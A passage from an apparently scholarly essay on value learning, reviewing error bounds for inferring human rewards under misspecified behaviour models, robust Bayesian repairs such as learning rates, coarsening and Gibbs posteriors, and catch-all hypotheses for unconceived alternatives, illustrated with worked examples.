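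A small error in the assumed model of a person's behaviour can produce a large error in the inferred values. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any data set, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as desired in every situation. The recorded actions are this person's most likely ones, yet the true parameters of the person's values differ from the inferred ones by at least half the width of the possible range.

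In one illustration, actions and θ are both numbers between 0 and 1, and a higher θ means a preference for higher actions. The learner sees one action, exactly 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but the person has a bias that multiplies the odds of choosing an action in a tiny interval around 1 by a billion. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats.

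Such a person would choose an action in the interval only about three times in 10,000, so an ordinary data set would rarely mislead the learner this way. Hong and colleagues think this construction is unlikely to arise in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the recorded actions.

Their positive result rules out such cases by assuming that both the true and the assumed behaviour are strongly log-concave. This means that the log-probability of any action, as a function of θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c > 0 everywhere. The expected squared error is then at most

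(2/c) × KL divergence

where the divergence is an average over the situations the person actually meets. The idea behind the bound is that the inferred parameters fit the person's behaviour at least as well as the true ones do. The advantage in fit can't exceed the KL divergence at the true parameters, because no fit can be better than perfect. And since the curve bends by at least c, parameters far from the best fit would have to fit much worse.

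The bound on the squared error is proportional to the KL divergence, so the divergence has to fall to a quarter to halve the limit on the error itself. Suppose tea is worth 1 more than coffee to someone, but a slight habit makes her choose as if it were worth 0.85 more. She takes tea 70% of the time instead of 73%, a divergence of 0.0023 nats. The learner infers 0.85, so the squared error is 0.0225. If the possible differences in value run from −2 to 2, c is about 0.09 and the bound is 0.05. If they run from −5 to 5, c falls to 0.006 and the bound rises to 0.8, because very consistent choices reveal little about the strength of a preference.

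Log-concavity implies that as a reward parameter θ rises, an action can't become less attractive and then more attractive again. If raising the reward for chocolate makes someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further won't reverse this. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception in a three-by-three grid, where going up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

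They also show that the KL divergence grows at most linearly with an error in the discount rate or the transition model, but the constants can be very large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the upper bound is 167 nats per choice, which is too high to be informative.

### Tests with simulated and real people

Their experiments are more informative about typical errors. In three small grids, simulated people tried to avoid lava and reach either a goal worth 3 or a nearer stopping place worth 1. Their moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some people underestimated this chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. The learner inferred the goal's value on the assumption that people had neither bias. Its error grew as the biases became stronger, but small divergences in behaviour led only to small errors.

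The next experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the position of the pad from 10,000 observations. The same pattern appeared with simulated players who misjudged the power of the engines and with those who were still learning the game.

Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then changed the learner's model of the players step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the model got closer to the imitation.

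Each of these tests had only one unknown number, so errors could not cancel each other as they could with the party and the hangover. In the last test, the model improved by mixing in the behaviour it was meant to predict. Adding hyperbolic discounting to a model does not guarantee steady progress towards the truth.

### Preferences that depend on hidden states

A chatbot sees what a user types but not the user's goals, beliefs or mood, though these affect which answer is better. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that estimates a model of how such hidden states change and how they affect its observations. The learner uses this model to update its beliefs about the hidden state at each step, then fits a Bradley–Terry model to people's comparisons of whole interactions.

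An error in the model enters every update, so it could build up over a conversation. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected error in the beliefs is at most the error added at each step divided by 1 − α, where

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ)

and α must be below 1. Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the predictions for the next hidden state from any two current ones, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. If the overlaps are 0.8 and 0.5, α is 0.5, so the errors can at most double. If both are 0.5, α is 1.25 and there is no guarantee.

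The bound on the error in the reward parameters has three parts. The first comes from having a limited number of comparisons and shrinks as more arrive. The second comes from the wrong beliefs, and the third from a correction that keeps the calculation stable. More comparisons do not directly reduce the last two parts, and their sum is proportional to the square root of the belief error. To halve that sum, developers would have to cut the belief error to a quarter of its size.

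The bound describes how errors scale better than how large they are. It contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the interaction and reaches about 22,000 after five steps if all features and weights have size at most 1. It also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the true dynamics are in the hypothesis class. The condition on α is also restrictive. If a user keeps the same goal throughout a conversation, different goals never lead to the same next state, so κ_P is 0 and α can't be below 1. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can be too conservative for systems that change slowly or almost predictably.

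### Where the results conflict

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both Skalse and Abate's work and Hong and colleagues' construction as evidence that wrong models of behaviour are dangerous. The two groups reach different results about discount rates, but both can be true because they start from different premises. Skalse and Abate say that an arbitrarily small mistake in the discount rate can leave a large error in the inferred values, whereas Hong and colleagues say that the squared error is at most proportional to the mistake.

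| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues | Zolnouri and Cayci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions considered | All, for the main results | Those with a uniquely identifiable θ | Weighted sums of known features |
| Error measured by | Ranking of policies | Squared distance in θ | Distance in weights, scaled by the data |
| Amount of data | Unlimited | Finite | Finite |
| Result must hold for | Every possible true reward function | The true θ, on average over data sets | The true weights, with high probability |

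In the party example, the effect of a wrong discount rate depends on what the learner assumes about the rewards. If the learner knows that there is no hangover, the only unknown is the value of the party, and a wrong rate makes no difference. It also helps to know only that no reward or penalty can be larger than 10. The hangover can then be no worse than about −9, so changing the rate from 0.9 to 0.95 shifts the comparison by less than 0.45. The woman's preference for the party was worth 1, so this shift doesn't reverse it.

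Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but they point out that the restricted set must still contain the true function. A narrower hypothesis class therefore makes errors in the observation model less harmful but is more likely to exclude the true function.

They also object to Hong and colleagues' premises because real data rarely single out one best reward function, the numerical distance between two reward functions is a poor guide to how much their optimal behavior differs, and nobody has shown that log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues list all three points as limitations or future work.

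The remaining disagreement is about how much the worst case should count. Skalse and Abate call for caution because no guarantee is available and human behaviour will never fit a model exactly. Hong and colleagues are encouraged that natural biases did little damage in their tests. Neither group measured how often serious errors would occur with realistic reward functions. Such errors can be rare but severe, as they were in Freedman and colleagues' simulations of wrong choice sets.

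### From the inferred reward to the action

Hong and colleagues do not try to bound regret. They explain that the reason to infer a reward function, rather than copy the person, is to use it in new environments, and some environments turn small errors in the inferred reward into large losses. Bounding regret therefore requires bounding the error in the inferred value of every option the agent can reach. If each error is at most e, the regret is at most 2e, because the agent can overrate its choice by at most e and underrate the best option by at most e.

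For the garden robot with a limit of 2 litres, e is 0.05 and the regret can't exceed 0.1. With a limit of 30, e is 42.75. The robot's data cover only the first 2 litres, so it can't use them to tell these cases apart. An agent that maximises the inferred value will tend to pick the options it overrates most, so new abilities can turn a harmless error into a serious one without any change in what the agent has learned.

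Feedback on the new options helps only if the hypothesis class can fit it. Suppose the robot has its 1,000 ratings, overwaters the lawn with 30 litres, and receives an accurate rating of −15. The best-fitting w falls from 0.925 to 0.35, which is still positive, so the robot uses 30 litres again. After the third such rating, w is slightly negative and the robot stops watering. Every straight line in its class gives zero litres a value of zero, so the ratings it receives from then on cannot change w.

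## What robust Bayesian statistics can and cannot repair

The garden robot was sure of its estimate for 30 litres because it treated a straight line as the exact truth. Statisticians use inexact models all the time, and robust Bayesian statistics tries to limit the errors these models cause. When Berk's theorem holds, the posterior settles on the hypothesis nearest the truth. But a posterior can also stay concentrated for a long time on hypotheses far worse than the nearest one, and a tiny change to the model can reverse the conclusion.

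### A mixture that predicts better than its members

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted a standard regression model to artificial data. The model predicts a number from a weighted sum of up to 50 inputs, plus noise of a constant size. Only four inputs actually mattered. The researchers tossed a coin for each data point. On heads, they drew the inputs at random and added noise to the outcome. On tails, they set the inputs and the outcome to zero, so the point fit the correct weights exactly. The hypothesis class contained the correct weights, and the model was wrong only because it assumed equal noise everywhere.

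The posterior moved to models with more and more inputs, even though the noiseless data points should have helped. These models predicted new outcomes badly and overstated their accuracy. The posterior recovered only at very large sample sizes, and needed even more data when the researchers allowed 100 inputs. When the noise was constant, ordinary Bayesian inference did very well with either limit on the number of inputs. In a variant of the experiment, discarding the noiseless half of the data also fixed the problem.

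Grünwald and van Ommen call the cause hypercompression. Each hypothesis assumes constant noise, but the Bayesian forecast averages many hypotheses, and the average need not have constant noise. The overcomplicated hypotheses make similar predictions when the inputs are zero and different ones elsewhere, so their average is more precise at zero. This average matches the real pattern of noise more closely than any single hypothesis does, and it has a very low log-loss on the noiseless points. The hypotheses keep their weight because their average forecasts well, even though each one forecasts poorly by itself.

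If the model and prior were correct, the Bayesian forecast would beat the true hypothesis by K nats of total log-loss with probability at most e⁻ᴷ. After about 90 observations, the forecast was more than 30 nats ahead of the best hypothesis in the class, which would happen less than once in 10¹³ runs if the model and prior were correct. Grünwald and van Ommen did not prove that the posterior would stay wrong forever with unlimited inputs, but their experiments suggest it would.

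### Opposite conclusions from nearly identical models

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, start with a case in which small mistakes do little harm. A bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the always-heads coin is 0.91. That probability barely changes if the count of coins is off by two or if the fair coins are slightly unbalanced.

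In the next example, the task is to estimate the mean of a continuous quantity between 0 and 1. The model has one parameter θ with a uniform prior. Most observations fall near 0 when θ is near 0, and near 1 when θ is near 1. After a single observation of 0.5, the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5 by symmetry.

A second model multiplies the first model's probability density by a billionth in a tiny interval around 0.5, for every θ below 0.999. The interval can be arbitrarily narrow, so the two models can give every event almost the same probability. But the observation falls inside the interval, so under the second model it is far more likely for values of θ above 0.999 than for the rest. The share of the probability on those values rises from 0.001 to about 0.999, and the estimated mean jumps to nearly 1. Making the same change for every θ above 0.001 instead moves the estimate to nearly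 0.

The general theorem covers most models of continuous data and any quantity of interest. It concerns all models within some small total variation distance of the original. If the data are precise enough, the posterior estimates from these models span at least the quantity's whole range under the original prior, however many observations there are. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, obtain a similar result when they fix the prior distribution of any finite number of moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on). The estimated mean can still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

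One objection is that nobody would write down the altered model in advance, because nobody would know where to put the gap. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior in a set always depends on the data, so this objection would rule out every search for one. They grant that worst-case bounds are not the only measure of robustness.

The altered model also looks absurd after the fact, since it gave the actual observation about a millionth of the probability that the original did. To see whether the result needs such extremes, Owhadi and colleagues require every distribution in the class to give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. In their numerical case, the highest posterior estimate that any allowed prior can produce is

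1 / (1 + 1/α²)

At α = 1 this is 0.5, the same as before the data, because data that are equally likely under every hypothesis give no reason to favor one over another. At α = 2 it is 0.8, and at α = 10 it is 0.99. They conclude that learning and robustness conflict. If the data can distinguish between hypotheses under a model class, the choice of prior can also affect the result.

Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, shows how much depends on the measure of closeness. With likelihoods scaled to a maximum of 1,

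distance between posteriors ≤ (average change in log-likelihood) / Z

Here the distance is total variation, and both the average change and the average likelihood, Z, are taken over the prior. By this standard the two models in the example are far apart, since the log-likelihood of the observation differs by ln 10⁹, or 20.7 nats, for nearly every θ. Small changes are guaranteed to have small effects, but the guarantee weakens as data accumulate because Z shrinks. Sprungk confirms this sensitivity. Cutting a tiny region around the truth out of the prior hardly changes the prior, but in the long run the posterior ends up somewhere else, because the prior no longer meets the grain-of-truth condition. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) extends the stability results for priors beyond small changes.

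Value inference is partly protected from brittleness. Inference with a finite number of outcomes is robust in the sense of the coin example, and the taxi records only "fast" or "slow". A robot arm that measures the force of a push to many decimal places is less protected. For continuous problems, Owhadi and colleagues suggest using coarser models.

### Giving the data less weight

Jewson, whose 2026 review describes a new and fast-moving field, separates repairs to the posterior's width from repairs to the estimate at its centre. The simplest repair to the width raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

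P(h | data) ∝ P(data | h)^η P(h)

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the agent learns nothing. For values between 0 and 1, each observation counts as a fraction η of an observation.

The learning rate η can correct one of the taxi's mistakes exactly. When the weather came in ten-day spells, the taxi's posterior had a standard deviation of 0.05 when it should have been 0.16. Setting η = 0.1 makes the 100 days count as ten, which gives the correct figure. A model with several parameters is harder to correct, because the sandwich covariance may require a different correction in each direction. Jewson notes that a single learning rate cannot in general get them all right.

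Grünwald's SafeBayes chooses η from the data. In the regression experiment, it tried a series of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it went through the data in order, predicted every observation from the earlier ones, and added up the average log-loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. This total is low only if the individual hypotheses are good. SafeBayes chose values below 1, did far better than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong, and did only slightly worse when the model was right. The usual Bayesian methods for choosing η failed because they score the averaged forecast, which can score well through hypercompression even when the individual hypotheses are poor.

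Grünwald and van Ommen also explain why a lower learning rate η works. For a small enough η, the new posterior equals the ordinary posterior of a different model, in which the nearest hypothesis matches the truth exactly. The usual convergence theorems then apply. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) describes a condition under which a suitable rate exists. SafeBayes thus restores the posterior's convergence to the nearest wrong hypothesis.

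With any fixed rate above zero, the posterior still becomes certain in the end. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, let the rate fall as data arrive. They assume that the records are a slightly corrupted version of data that do follow the model, so they update on the two being close rather than identical. If KL divergence measures closeness and the size of the gap has an exponential prior, the result is approximately a learning rate of

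η = 1 / (1 + n/α)

The n observations then count as only nη observations, a number that never exceeds α. Setting α = 1/(2ε²) tolerates an error of about ε in a fair coin's share of heads, so a tolerance of two percentage points gives α = 1,250.

Suppose a coin has an even chance of being exactly fair, and 51% of 100,000 tosses land heads. An ordinary posterior gives fairness a probability of about one in two million. The coarsened posterior gives it 0.96, since faulty records could easily explain an excess of one percentage point. If 56% land heads, the coarsened posterior also rejects fairness, giving it a probability of 0.004. The drawback is that the coarsened posterior stays wide even when the model is more accurate than its users feared.

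### Changing the loss, the tails or the prior

A Gibbs posterior drops the likelihood and uses a loss L that measures how badly a parameter value does on the data:

P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) exp(−w L(θ, data))

*Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses* (2020) describes an ordinary posterior from a wrong model as accidentally misspecified and a Gibbs posterior as purposely so. The Gibbs posterior targets the quantity of interest directly, without modelling how the data arise. This is appealing because, as the statistician David Freedman warned in a line quoted in *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2023), the parameters of a wrong model may be "meaningless – except perhaps as descriptive statistics". But the weight w is arbitrary, and doubling it narrows the posterior without changing the best value of θ.

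One example in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) estimates the smallest treatment effect that matters to patients. No learning rate on the likelihood could overcome the bias from the wrong model. A Gibbs posterior produced 95% intervals that contained the right answer 95% of the time when its learning rate was calibrated for that purpose. SafeBayes tended to choose too high a rate, which made the intervals too narrow.

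Heavy-tailed models protect against outliers. Under a bell curve, an observation pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance r from the centre, so one absurd rating can outweigh many sensible ones. Student's t distribution replaces the bell curve with a density proportional to

(1 + r²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2)

where a lower ν means heavier tails. At ν = 3, the pull of an observation ten units away falls from 10 to 0.39. Jewson reports that even these tails can be too light in some regressions, which led to a distribution with heavier ones. Heavy tails were not designed for data like Grünwald and van Ommen's, where the troublesome points fitted perfectly.

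Sensitivity analysis keeps Bayes' rule and repeats the calculation for every prior π in a set Π. For a quantity U, it reports the range

from min E_π[U | data] to max E_π[U | data]

An agent could use this range in a worst-case decision rule. Analysts can also vary the likelihood, but Jewson says such formal analyses are rare, partly because different models often lack equivalent parameters. The brittleness theorems are also sensitivity analyses, but they cover sets so broad that the range excludes nothing.

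### The repairs applied to the taxi

The woman in the taxi chose the fast road on 50 dry days and the slow road on 50 icy ones. The table shows how each repair changes the odds that she "cares a lot" about speed, and what those odds become if the pattern continues for 1,000 days.

| Method | Odds after 100 days | Odds after 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 794 | 10²⁹ |
| Learning rate fixed at 0.1 | 1.95 | 794 |
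| Coarsened, α = 10 | 1.83 | 1.94 |
| Allowing for a random choice one day in ten | 199 | 10²³ |
| Gibbs, squared error of the forecast | 20 | 10¹³ |
| Gibbs, number of wrong guesses | 1 | 1 |
| Prior probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 | 88 to 7,100 | 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ |

A fixed learning rate of 0.1 takes the tenth root of the odds, so ten times as much data undo it. Coarsening holds the odds below 1.95 forever. (The random choices stand in for heavy tails, since a choice between two roads has no outliers.)

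The advice is wrong half the time under every method. The taxi takes the fast road when the odds are above about 2.1 and the slow road when they are below. The weather does not affect this choice because neither hypothesis includes ice, and changing the exponent cannot add it.

SafeBayes would generally detect no problem in this case and leave the learning rate at 1. It chooses the rate by how well a random draw from the posterior predicts her choices. The 60% hypothesis predicts them better than the 30% one, so these predictions improve as the 60% hypothesis gains weight.

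Sensitivity analysis can give false reassurance. Every prior in the last row leads to the fast road, so a designer who checked them all would conclude that the data determined the choice. The check would reveal the fault only if the set of hypotheses included one about ice, and a designer who had thought of ice would already have included it in the model.

The two Gibbs rows show how much the result depends on the choice of loss. Both hypotheses predict her road correctly on half the days, so counting wrong predictions leaves the odds even, while squared error favours "cares a lot" by 20 to 1. Statisticians choose a loss by deciding which errors matter and then measuring them. In a clinical trial, for example, they can ask patients whether they feel better. For the taxi, the error that matters is a drive that frightens her or makes her late for no reason, but the record contains only roads.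 If the loss included her complaints, the taxi would learn to avoid complaints, and it would need an observation model to infer her fear of skidding from them. In Dragan's restaurant example, a loss based on users' ratings would favour the hacked booking.

The methods for setting learning rates have the same limit. Jewson lists several that try to match the posterior's width to how much the estimate would vary over repeated samples. They can make a 95% interval contain the parameter that minimises the expected loss in about 95% of those samples. In the taxi example, that parameter is the long-run share of fast-road days, which is different from what she wants on an icy morning. The exponent also can't distinguish a person from one whose values and rationality are both reversed, because both hypotheses give the same behaviour equal probability, and equal probabilities raised to the same power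 are still equal.

### What a defender can claim

An unsure machine still behaves better than a falsely certain one, because a certain machine stops asking. At odds of 794 to 1, the woman's answer to "which road today?" was worth too little for the taxi to keep asking. At 1.95 to 1, on the same assumptions, the answer is worth 0.27, so the taxi keeps asking. Each morning she names the right road and gets to work safely, though the taxi never learns why she chooses it. With coarsening, the taxi keeps asking indefinitely, whereas a fixed rate of 0.1 brings it back to 794 to 1 after 1,000 days.

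Coarsening also addresses one of Skalse and Abate's worries. Their theorem on small disturbances covers two people with opposite preferences, one who chooses tea 50.25% of the time and another who chooses it 49.75% of the time. After a million choices by the first person, an ordinary posterior would typically favour her true preference over the opposite one by about e⁵⁰ to 1. If her records understated how often she chose tea by half a percentage point, it would favour the wrong preference just as strongly. Coarsening with α = 1,250 would typically keep the odds near 1.06 to 1 in either case, so the robot would have good reason to ask her what she wants.

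Hypercompression, in which a machine's averaged forecast has a lower log-loss than its best single hypothesis, can be a sign that the model is wrong. A lead of 30 nats is strong evidence of this, even if nobody knows how the model is wrong. The test misses simple cases, because an average of two hypotheses can never beat the better one over the whole record. After 100 days, the taxi's forecast was 0.69 nats behind its better hypothesis. Owhadi and colleagues suggest looking outside strict Bayesian inference for a stability condition, for instance by comparing simulated data with real data.

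A machine that chooses its own questions has more to gain from robust inference, because a wrong model can also lead it to ask the wrong questions. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) uses a Gibbs posterior both to choose measurements and to learn from them. In one test, the learner had to find two hidden objects from the strength of their signals. When some readings were corrupted, the new method found both objects and the ordinary Bayesian method did not. Barlas and colleagues point out that few methods exist for choosing a learning rate before any data have arrived. A robot with a new owner would face the same problem, because it would have no data about that owner yet.

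The most promising reply to the objection about unobserved values is that statisticians already make inferences about other hidden quantities. Nobody sees how the same patient would have fared both with and without a drug, yet *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) proposes choosing the learning rate by scoring the posterior's accuracy about a causal effect. Designers of value-learning machines could calibrate their learning rates on tasks where they know the goal, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with their blueprints. If a rate of 0.1 made the machine's 95% intervals contain the builder's real goal 95% of the time, that would be a reasonable starting rate in someone's home. It would carry over only if people who are still deciding what they want depart from the observation model about as much as Laidlaw and colleagues' builders, who never had to make that decision.

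## Adding a hypothesis that none of the others is true

None of these repairs can add ice to the taxi's hypotheses. A designer who hasn't thought of ice can't add it either, but can still allow for the chance that a hypothesis is missing. In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed that the learner give some probability to the catch-all hypothesis that none of the named hypotheses is true.

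### Eliminating rivals from an incomplete list

Scientists and detectives often accept an explanation because they have ruled out its rivals. This works only if the true explanation was on their list. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, argued in 2006 that scientists' lists have often been incomplete. In the episodes he studied, scientists settled on the last surviving theory, but other scientists later preferred one that the first group had never considered. He concluded that today's fundamental theories probably also have equally plausible rivals that nobody has thought of, which he calls unconceived alternatives.

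*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* puts the argument in Bayesian terms. Suppose the best theory has probability 0.3, its known rivals 0.4 and the catch-all 0.3. If the evidence rules out every known rival but doesn't bear on the catch-all, the best theory's probability rises only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5. Without a catch-all, the same evidence would have raised it to 1.

The paper doubts that history supports such a large catch-all. In past episodes, people failed to notice alternatives that existed, but this doesn't show that any exist now. If a theory survived for generations despite serious attempts to replace it, that would be evidence against missing rivals, though today's scientists wouldn't live to see it. Rowbottom argues in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* that the challenge doesn't depend on a prediction from history. Evidence can show that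 a theory is better than the rivals people have considered, but calling it probably true also requires some reason to think that no serious rival is missing.

The same gap can matter in a criminal trial. Suppose a court convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.95. If innocent explanations that nobody has thought of have a combined probability of 0.06, the court must acquit, however implausible the defence's own story is. Jellema (2022) argues in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives* that courts may treat their list of explanations as complete unless they have good reason to suspect that a plausible one is missing.

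### Three objections

Critics ask where the catch-all's prior would come from, since it has no content that people could compare with that of named theories. Shimony himself declined to give it a number. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, discusses Patrick Maher's attempt to label future theories by their order of appearance and assign them probabilities using measures of theoretical virtues such as simplicity. Romanovskiy thinks a prior for the catch-all is very hard to justify in general, but doesn't claim to prove that it is impossible.

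The likelihood is harder still. Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the evidence E, which now has an extra term for the catch-all C:

P(E) = P(H₁) P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) P(E | Hₙ) + P(C) P(E | C)

Theories that nobody has formulated may predict the evidence E or rule it out. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Rowbottom quotes, called the question of the catch-all's likelihood "utterly intractable", because answering it would mean predicting the future history of science. The odds between two named hypotheses don't depend on that likelihood, but as Jellema points out, they give the probability of either hypothesis only if the two cover every possibility.

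John Earman, another philosopher of science, raised two objections to the obvious way of handling a new theory, which is to "shave off" some of the catch-all's probability and give it to that theory. He worried that theories proposed late would have little chance of being accepted. If the catch-all starts at 0.1 and each new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth starts at about 0.0001. He also thought that shaving off misdescribes scientific revolutions, which change people's ideas of what is possible.

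### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, accept that the catch-all hypothesis has no definite prior or likelihood, and build a version of Bayesianism that needs neither. They start from the set of all probability functions over the possible data. A named hypothesis is one or more of these functions, and the catch-all is the set of the rest.

In Wenmackers and Romeijn's "vocal" version, the catch-all's prior and likelihood appear in every calculation as symbols without values. Most results then contain unknowns, but these cancel in the odds between named hypotheses. The "silent" version leaves the catch-all out and makes every probability conditional on the truth being among the named hypotheses. They recommend a hybrid, in which the learner uses the silent version until someone proposes a new hypothesis.

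At that point a second update rule applies. The learner gives the newcomer a prior p, as though it had been on the list from the beginning, and rescales the old priors:

new prior of Hᵢ = (1 − p) × old prior of Hᵢ

Bayes' rule then updates the probabilities using all the evidence so far. Adding the new hypothesis lowers the probability of every old one by the same factor, so the odds between any two old hypotheses stay the same.

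Their example is a food inspector who tests dishes for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a clean kitchen and 20% in a dirty one. All five dishes she tests are positive. This has probability 10⁻¹⁰ if the kitchen is clean and 0.00032 if it is dirty, so from even odds she reaches 3.2 million to 1 for "dirty". But the result is very unlikely under both hypotheses, so she suspects that her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive. If all three hypotheses get equal priors, the same five tests favour "contaminated strips" over "dirty kitchen" by 3,125 to 1, while the odds of "dirty" against "clean" remain 3.2 million to 1.

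Wenmackers and Romeijn say that the catch-all's prior can't run out in the way Earman feared, because it has no definite value. The drawback is that the inspector never learns how probable any hypothesis is, only how probable it would be if the truth were on her current list. Their rules also don't specify when she should start looking for a new hypothesis.

### Which versions find the truth

An ordinary Bayesian whose prior gives the true hypothesis positive probability eventually forecasts correctly. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, ask whether an open-minded Bayesian does too, once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis. Every version of open-minded Bayesianism does if only finitely many new hypotheses are ever proposed, because after the last one the learner is an ordinary Bayesian again. Convergence can fail when new false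 hypotheses keep arriving forever.

The silent version doesn't limit how much probability a new hypothesis may get. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the learner has already considered the hypothesis that it does. Every so often, someone proposes a hypothesis on which the next toss is certain to be tails, and the learner gives it a probability of 0.2. Each time, the learner's forecast for tails is at least 0.2, twice the true probability, and these errors never stop.

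Sterkenburg and de Heide give the hybrid version a fixed reserve of prior probability for all new hypotheses. It can still fail, because a new hypothesis can be made to fit past data perfectly. After 20 tosses of a fair coin, the true hypothesis has given the observed sequence a probability of about one in a million. Someone who has seen the sequence can propose a hypothesis that gives it probability 1. Even with a prior of 1/1000, this hypothesis becomes about 1,000 times as probable as the true one, and it may assign a 90% probability to heads on the next toss. Once it has failed, another can replace it, though this takes more tosses if the replacement has a smaller prior. New hypotheses therefore get too much probability here, the opposite of Earman's fear that they would get too little.

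Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is a "forward-looking" learner, which treats each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the learner itself did. The new hypothesis's posterior therefore starts out equal to its prior, and only later data can raise it. With this rule and a limited reserve, the learner's forecasts of the next observation converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Sterkenburg and de Heide suspect that its long-range forecasts converge too, but have no proof.

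Under this rule, the food inspector could not count the five positive tests that suggested "contaminated strips" as evidence for it, so its probability would start at one third instead of 0.9997. She would have to order more dishes, and two more positive tests would raise the probability to 0.93. Wenmackers and Romeijn designed their version so that she could stop after five tests.

### Keeping the old odds

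In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a general rule, now called reverse Bayesianism, for people who become aware of new possibilities. If someone thought A twice as likely as B before, they should still think so afterwards. Just as Bayes' rule keeps the ratios among the remaining possibilities when evidence excludes some, reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratios among the existing possibilities when new ones are added. Romanovskiy shows that, combined with a catch-all, the rule yields Earman's shaving off. If two theories have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and the catch-all has 0.2, a third theory might take 0.15 from the catch-all, leaving it with 0.05, while the first two keep their probabilities.

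Romanovskiy values the rule because it changes beliefs as little as possible, but argues that it has exceptions. In the food inspector's list, "dirty kitchen" means that the kitchen is dirty and the test strips are sound. Suppose she asks only whether the kitchen is dirty. Before she thought of contamination, the odds were 3.2 million to 1. Now she is almost sure that the tests are worthless, so if contamination has nothing to do with hygiene, the odds return to about even. The rule therefore fails for this question, although it still holds for the hypotheses in her original list.

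Romanovskiy sees a proposal by Michael Strevens as a fallback for when the old odds can't be trusted. Under this proposal, the learner draws up a new list of hypotheses, assigns them new priors, and applies Bayes' rule to all the evidence collected so far.

### New ideas as finer distinctions

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson disagrees with the many philosophers who conclude from these difficulties that standard Bayesianism can't handle new ideas. In standard Bayesianism, the possibilities must cover everything that could be true, so someone who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a poetry collection must also have a probability for its being neither. The catch-all follows from the ordinary rules of probability, whether or not the person ever thinks of anything new.

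On de Canson's "refinement view", having a new idea means splitting an old possibility into finer ones. Someone who learns that poems can be in prose divides "poems" into prose poems and verse. Someone who first hears of short stories divides "neither" into short stories and whatever remains. Both can now make a distinction they couldn't make before, and the probabilities have the same structure in both cases.

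De Canson also denies that the catch-all is uniquely hard to assess. A person whose friend loves experimental writing has good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems, without knowing what. A physicist who knows how many past theories failed has reason to doubt the current ones. A layperson told that the candidates are supersymmetry, quantum gravity or something else may understand the first two no better than the third. If Bayesians refused to use any proposition whose probability is hard to judge, they would have to give up many ordinary ones too.

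These replies show that evidence can inform the catch-all's prior. They are less help with its likelihood, because knowing that a friend likes unusual books doesn't help much in predicting the parcel's weight.

### What "something else" is worth

These philosophers write about belief. A machine that acts on people's values also has to evaluate each action for the case where people value something that none of its other hypotheses describes. Applying the catch-all hypothesis to value inference therefore goes beyond their arguments, and the numbers below are made up.

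A value learner's catch-all first needs a broader definition. It must also cover unknown reward functions that predict exactly what a named one predicts. Wenmackers and Romeijn identify a hypothesis by the probabilities it gives to the data. "Spare the rug" and "don't wake the baby" predicted the same walks, so under that definition they are one hypothesis, and the catch-all doesn't include "don't wake the baby".

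Suppose a household robot could clear some old boxes out of the attic. Its named hypotheses have a total probability of 0.95, and under all of them clearing the boxes is worth 1 more than leaving them. The catch-all has the remaining 0.05. If clearing the boxes loses L under the catch-all, the expected gain is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × L

This is positive if L is below 19 and negative if L is above 19. With a loss of 10, the robot expects to gain 0.45 and clears the attic. With a loss of 30, it expects to lose 0.55 and leaves the boxes alone.

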